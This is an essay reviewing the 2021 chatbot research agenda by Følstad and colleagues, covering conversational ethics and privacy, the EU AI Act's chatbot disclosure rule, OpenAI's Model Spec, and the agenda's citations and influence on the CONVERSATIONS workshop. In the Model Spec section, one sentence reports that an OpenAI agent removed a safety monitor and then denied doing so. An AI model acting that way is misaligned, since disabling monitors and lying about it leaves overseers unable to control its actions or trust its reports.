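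People who build chatbots may also take on legal duties without realising it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines "provider" to include any business that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. That could well cover a shop owner who builds a chatbot for the shop's website.

### What conversation adds to ethics

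The agenda's last topic covers how designers should reflect ethical and privacy concerns, how their choices affect users' trust, and how to identify and deal with unethical uses. In 2021, there was no shortage of general principles. Europe had its data protection law, the GDPR, and an expert group had given the European Commission seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy and fairness. What Følstad and colleagues missed was work on the problems that conversation itself creates. They name several of these without explaining them much:

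- **Human-likeness.** A chatbot that sounds like a considerate person may win more trust than its answers deserve.
- **Consent.** Someone may agree to discuss a late parcel and end up mentioning an illness, because a conversation has no fixed limits.
- **Oversharing.** A web form asks for a name and an order number, whereas a friendly follow-up question can draw out much more.
- **Third parties.** Someone who asks for advice about a colleague may reveal that colleague's private life, and the colleague never agreed to this.

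Følstad and colleagues use the vague term "third-party interactions", which could refer to people discussed in the conversation or to outside companies that receive it. Both cases have become more of a problem since 2021, because people now bring personal quarrels to general-purpose chatbots, and chatbots pass information to other software.

Under this topic, Følstad and colleagues first propose identifying such problems, whether in one field or in general. Their second direction is ethics by design, which extends the older idea of privacy by design. Developers build protections into the chatbot instead of writing a policy after it is finished. The coffee shop's address function, for example, would have no access to payment details, and the chatbot would not ask for personal information it did not need. They also include avoiding discrimination, dealing with models whose workings nobody can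 inspect, and preventing misuse. They suggest adapting the expert group's seven requirements to conversation.

These requirements are a sensible starting point, but they can conflict. A company has to know which users speak a dialect to find out whether its chatbot serves them worse, and privacy is a good reason not to collect that information. The company could instead pay volunteers from each group to test the chatbot, which protects customers' privacy but costs more. A small business can't tell from a list of requirements how much it should spend on this.

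Memory raises a similar conflict. According to Mowshowitz, under OpenAI's Spec, models should not give away private information, but should work what they know about the user into a reply silently or naturally when possible. This makes conversation smoother, but it may also make oversharing harder to notice, since users who never see an old remark come up again have little reason to ask whether the chatbot still remembers it.

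### The duty to say that it is a machine

Følstad and colleagues considered one rule in the proposed AI Act particularly relevant to chatbots. It would require service providers to make sure that users know when they are dealing with a machine. The rule is now Article 50(1) of the Act. According to the European Commission, it has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines for breaking the Act's transparency rules can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

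The EU amended the Act just before that date, which left some room for confusion. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), reports that the amendment appeared on 24 July and took effect three days later. The amendment gave some companies until 2 December to comply with a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms that this delay did not extend to the requirement that chatbots identify themselves. Since 2 December has passed, both duties now apply.

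Under Article 50(1), if an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they learn, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The exceptions are cases where this is obvious and some law enforcement systems. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) limits the exception for obvious cases to those with "almost no doubt left". A coding tool that only professional developers can use may qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers might take for a person's does not. Providers do not meet the requirement just by mentioning AI in the terms and conditions or calling the chatbot an "assistant".

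The rule makes a small part of ethics by design compulsory, because the provider must build the notice into the system. Its scope does not exactly match the agenda's idea of a chatbot, since it excludes simple rule-based auto-replies and includes AI agents whenever they may deal with people. For example, an agent that emails a hotel must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The European Commission accepts that a provider cannot always predict whom an agent will meet, so the agent must identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

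Disclosure is a harder question when people and chatbots work together. If an employee properly reviews an AI-drafted reply before sending it, the customer does not have to be told that AI was used. This seems reasonable, because a person has taken responsibility for the answer, but much depends on what counts as a proper review. Under the guidelines, the possibility of human review is not enough, and an employee who approves a draft every ten seconds is barely reviewing them.

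Disclosure also solves only one of the problems that Følstad and colleagues raised. It prevents people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, but people who know they are talking to software can still overshare, and some of Replika's users still become attached to it. The European Commission partly recognises this. It considers repeated reminders likely to be necessary for risky uses such as companion chatbots, health advice and complaints handling, but warns that people may stop noticing them. The notices have to suit children, older people and people with disabilities where these groups are likely to use the system, but Article 50(1) does not require the rest of the conversation to work equally well for them.

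### Whose values?

Følstad and colleagues also asked whose values, and which ones, should guide chatbot design "within a global marketplace", but offered no answer. OpenAI's Model Spec, updated on 29 October 2026, is one developer's attempt to answer the question. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Model Spec's values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

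The procedure for settling conflicts, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, matters more than the list. OpenAI sets firm limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what developers allow. Most other rules are defaults that developers or users can change. OpenAI had explained in March that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its answer to the agenda's question is therefore mostly the user's values, within limits OpenAI chooses.

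One objection is that choosing the limits and defaults already requires moral judgments. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Spec, the model should help without insisting that the user first justify the business ethically. This respects the user's freedom, but someone who puts public health first could reasonably want a different default, and the people who might later smoke the cigarettes have no say in the conversation. OpenAI accepts that deciding what is "helpful and safe" involves values, and argues that the rules should therefore be public so that people can see and dispute the choices.

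Mowshowitz raises a different objection. He thinks the five values are good but often conflict, and that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach the model little about difficult cases. He also criticises OpenAI for dropping the instruction to love humanity when it cut "style guidance", because he does not think the instruction is a matter of style. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character, and he thinks the October update widened that difference.

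Publishing the rules does not guarantee that models follow them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin also reports that, a week earlier, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Still, the published text lets outsiders see that such behaviour fails OpenAI's own standard.

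OpenAI is also asking the public where they disagree with the new balance, and says that earlier criticism led to many changes. But its staff approve the final text. Customers of a company that uses OpenAI's models have even less influence, because the company's instructions normally take priority over theirs. If a coffee shop tells its chatbot to discuss only coffee, a customer who wants to ask how the shop treats its growers will probably have to ask a person.

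## How the agenda has been used since 2021

"Future Directions for Chatbot Research" has many citations, and its six topics structured the calls for papers at CONVERSATIONS in 2022 and 2023. It is much harder to tell whether it led to studies that researchers would not otherwise have done.

### Citations

OpenAlex, a free index of academic work, listed 233 works citing the paper as of late April 2026: 23 from 2022, 67 from 2023, 62 from 2024, 63 from 2025 and 18 from the first months of 2026. Scopus, a subscription index, listed 193 in March, according to Ulster University's page for the paper.

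The difference of 40 is probably due mainly to coverage. Scopus covers only the journals, books and conference series that its reviewers have selected, while OpenAlex also covers preprints, theses and other material from repositories. Timing explains little of the difference, because at the 2026 rate of four or five citations a month, one extra month would add only about five. Both totals normally include citations by the paper's fifteen authors.

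Most citations of the agenda must come from outside the workshop's proceedings. The 2024 meeting produced only 15 papers, so even if all of them cited the agenda, they would account for less than a quarter of a typical year's citations.

The number of studies citing the agenda each year has hardly changed since 2023, although research on chatbots grew quickly after ChatGPT. If the number of chatbot studies doubled between 2023 and 2025, the share citing the agenda roughly halved. The actual growth is difficult to measure. A search for "chatbot" misses many studies of language models, and Følstad and colleagues noted that related communities may not call their subject chatbot research. A search for "ChatGPT" includes papers in which researchers only used it to mark essays or write code.

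Submissions to the workshop, a rough measure of the growth, rose from 35 papers in 2024 to 62 in 2025, while citations of the agenda stayed level. But the organizers also moved the meeting from Greece to Germany and began calling it a symposium, and either change may have attracted more papers.

A citation count also shows little about how people use a paper. A marketing researcher might cite the agenda for its broad definition of a chatbot, and a nurse might cite it to support a remark that chatbots are common in health care, but neither needs the twelve directions. A researcher who takes a question from the agenda, or organizes a review under its six topics, is using it as an agenda, yet each of these citations counts the same in the total. The paper is easy to cite for definitions and background because it defines its terms carefully and includes a short literature review for each topic.

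### The calls for papers

Each year the organisers of CONVERSATIONS publish a call for papers that lists topics of interest. In the preface to the 2021 proceedings, Følstad and colleagues explain that they based that year's call on research directions identified over the series. The published agenda appeared more than three weeks after the submission deadline of 24 September, so the call was not a response to it.

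The call from CONVERSATIONS (2021) still used the older topic names, beginning with "user and communication studies". It also had a seventh topic, on large language models, which named GPT-3, Blender and Meena. So six of the agenda's authors were inviting papers on chatbots built with these models at about the time *Computing* accepted the agenda. They may have left large language models out of the twelve directions because they felt unable to add to a list that the workshop groups had drawn up in 2019.

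The 2022 call, which ISPR posted, was the first to use the agenda's six topics in the same order and almost the same words. The influence is clearest in the first topic. In 2021, the organisers had asked how personal, social and cultural factors affect people's use of chatbots. In 2022, they also asked how chatbots affect users, organisations and "society at large", which is the subject of the agenda's direction on social implications. They also kept the extra topic on language models, and the meeting took place a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

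For CONVERSATIONS 2023, the organisers kept all six topics but mentioned large language models under each. They invited work on prompt engineering and on "hallucinations", the false statements that such models generate. They also renamed "ethics and privacy" to "ethics and safety" and moved privacy into the topic's description.

### From six topics to five themes

The workshop used the agenda's structure for two calls. In 2024, as ISPR reported, the organisers widened the workshop's scope to human-centred AI, which covers how people use and live with AI systems of any kind, including systems that don't converse. They replaced the agenda's six topics with five themes, which they kept in the 2025 call, posted by ISPR, and in the call for CONVERSATIONS (2026).

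| Topic in the 2021 agenda | Closest match in the 2026 call |
|---|---|
| Users and implications | Chatbot research and design (users); generative AI and large language models (effects on society) |
| User experience and design | Chatbot research and design |
| Frameworks and platforms | Chatbot research and design |
| Chatbots for collaboration | Human–AI collaboration and decision making |
| Democratizing chatbots | Chatbot research and design |
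| Ethics and privacy | Trustworthy AI |

The fifth theme, human–AI interaction, has no single predecessor. The theme on generative AI is not in the agenda, but it grew out of the topic that the organisers added in 2021.

The headings still cover all six topics, but the descriptions under them have changed more. Until 2023, the collaboration topic in the calls included research on groups and teams, as it had in the agenda. The 2026 description mentions only partnerships between "humans and AI". This is a pity, because little is known yet about collaboration in larger groups.

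The organisers also stopped asking for work on measurement. In 2023, they put "evaluation" in the title of the user experience topic and asked how to carry out user-centred evaluations. Neither the title wording nor the question appears in the calls from 2024 onwards.

The organisers no longer mention privacy. Their description of trustworthy AI covers human oversight, fairness, transparency, accountability, and the well-being of society and the environment, which correspond to five of the European expert group's seven requirements. The other missing requirement is technical safety. The organisers added the alignment of AI systems with human values, which takes up the agenda's question about whose values should guide design. They also now ask for "justified" public trust.

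These omissions should not be given too much importance, because a call only gives examples of topics, and the organisers would surely consider a good paper on privacy. But Følstad and colleagues wrote the agenda to set priorities, and someone who read only the 2026 call would not guess that those priorities included privacy and shared measures.

The calls are also not independent evidence of uptake, because people who co-wrote the agenda helped run the meetings. All seven organisers of the 2026 meeting are co-authors. In 2021, six of the seven organisers were co-authors and seven more co-authors sat on the programme committee, so thirteen of the fifteen helped run that meeting. Their use of their own topics in 2022 shows only that they still believed in them. Their decision to drop the structure in 2024 is more informative, because nobody had a stronger reason to keep it. They seem to have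 concluded that "chatbot" was too narrow a heading for what researchers wanted to present.

### What researchers submitted

The proceedings are a better guide than the calls for papers to what other researchers found worth doing, because the organisers select papers but do not decide what researchers submit.

The 2021 volume has twelve papers, four each on insight into users, on collaboration and social interaction, and on user experience and design. The 2022 volume, edited by Følstad and colleagues, also has twelve, in one section on users and their experience and another on design and applications. The 2024 volume, *Chatbots and Human-Centered AI*, has sections on human–AI interaction, on education and social support, and on services for citizens and customers. None of the three volumes has a section on platforms or ethics. A section on trustworthy AI appeared in the 2025 volume, six years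 after the organisers added ethics to their topics.

Researchers still mostly submitted work on users and design, as they had before the agenda came out, so they did not cover its directions evenly. Platforms may have received less attention simply because engineers have other places to publish. The agenda lists several established conferences on dialogue systems and speech.

Work on language models soon followed. The papers listed in researchr's *conversations 2023* include one on a sales robot built on a large language model and a study of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Another, by Jan de Wit, covers the use of language models as simulated users for early, low-cost evaluations. A shop owner with no time to test a chatbot by hand could have one model play the customers while another answers them. However, simulated customers may not make the odd requests that real ones do, which are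 often the ones that cause trouble.

Researchers at Human-IST, a group at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, presented three papers at the 2025 meeting. According to Human-IST's *New conference papers* (2025), they covered generative AI in qualitative research and "synthetic relationships" with chatbots. The work on relationships fits the agenda's question about how social chatbots affect users' lives. The use of AI to do research does not fit any of the twelve directions, which treat chatbots as a subject of research rather than a research tool.

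### Did the agenda cause any research?

The 2021 proceedings help here because researchers submitted those papers before the agenda was published. Several of the studies that Følstad and colleagues summarise in the preface match its directions closely:

- Koebel and colleagues gathered experts' advice on designing chatbots for older adults with cognitive impairments, one of the user groups that the agenda wanted researchers to study.
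- Taule, Følstad and Fostervold examined how personnel staff, a chatbot and the rest of an organisation work together, which is an empirical investigation of human–chatbot collaboration.
- Kamoen, McCartan and Liebrecht compared three designs for a chatbot that informs voters, and looked at both the user experience and the benefit to the user.

These papers show that a study can match one of the agenda's directions without the published agenda having prompted it. If they had come out in 2023, they would have looked like responses to the agenda. The comparison is imperfect, because Følstad worked on both the agenda and one of the papers, and other researchers may have heard the ideas at earlier workshops. Such matches are to be expected, since active researchers drew up the list and presumably included work that they and their colleagues already wanted to do.

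The spread of ChatGPT explains the larger studies of recent years better than the 2021 workshop paper does. By the time researchers ran month-long trials of chatbot companionship, millions of people were using ChatGPT, and the effects of companionship had become a pressing question. OpenAI took part in one of the trials.

Better evidence would be a study whose authors say they chose their question because it was in the agenda, or a joint project to pursue one of its directions. An agenda probably has most influence where researchers gain little by acting alone. Researchers can study loneliness among chatbot users on their own, but a common scale for trust is useful only if others adopt it. The direction on shared measures was therefore the agenda's best chance of changing what researchers did. The signs are discouraging, since the two largest companionship trials measured dependence on a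 chatbot in different ways and the workshop's organisers no longer mention measurement in their calls.

### A rival view, and the question of a successor

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) challenges an assumption behind the whole agenda. It argues that chatbots give users an illusion of control while reducing their actual control, that people who rely on them too much lose skills, and that marginalised people bear the economic costs. It recommends more AI systems that do not converse, AI designed as modular infrastructure, and chatbots that leave more decisions to the user.

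The objection is to the chatbot as the standard form of AI, but it also applies to the 2021 paper. Følstad and colleagues wanted research that would help in "fully realizing the potential of chatbots", and they wanted to understand the harm that chatbots might do, but none of their twelve directions is about when a chatbot is the wrong tool. Someone who wants to change a delivery address may be better off with a form that shows the old address beside the new one. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same task with a chatbot and with a form, and compare how often they succeed. Comparing three chatbots, as the voting study did, can show which one is best but not whether voters needed a chatbot.

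Følstad and colleagues hoped that researchers would update their list regularly. The tenth CONVERSATIONS meeting, scheduled for Amsterdam on 23–25 November 2026, would have been a natural occasion for an update, since the agenda's five years had just ended and the 2019 discussions took place in the same city. The call announces a doctoral consortium to celebrate the anniversary, but no new agenda or session for drafting one. Until 2023, the organisers also invited proposals for two-hour group sessions, a format close to the one that produced the agenda. They removed that option in 2024, though they could still hold such discussions without inviting proposals.

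The proceedings of the November 2025 meeting came out in July 2026. If the Amsterdam papers follow the same schedule, they will appear in mid-2027.
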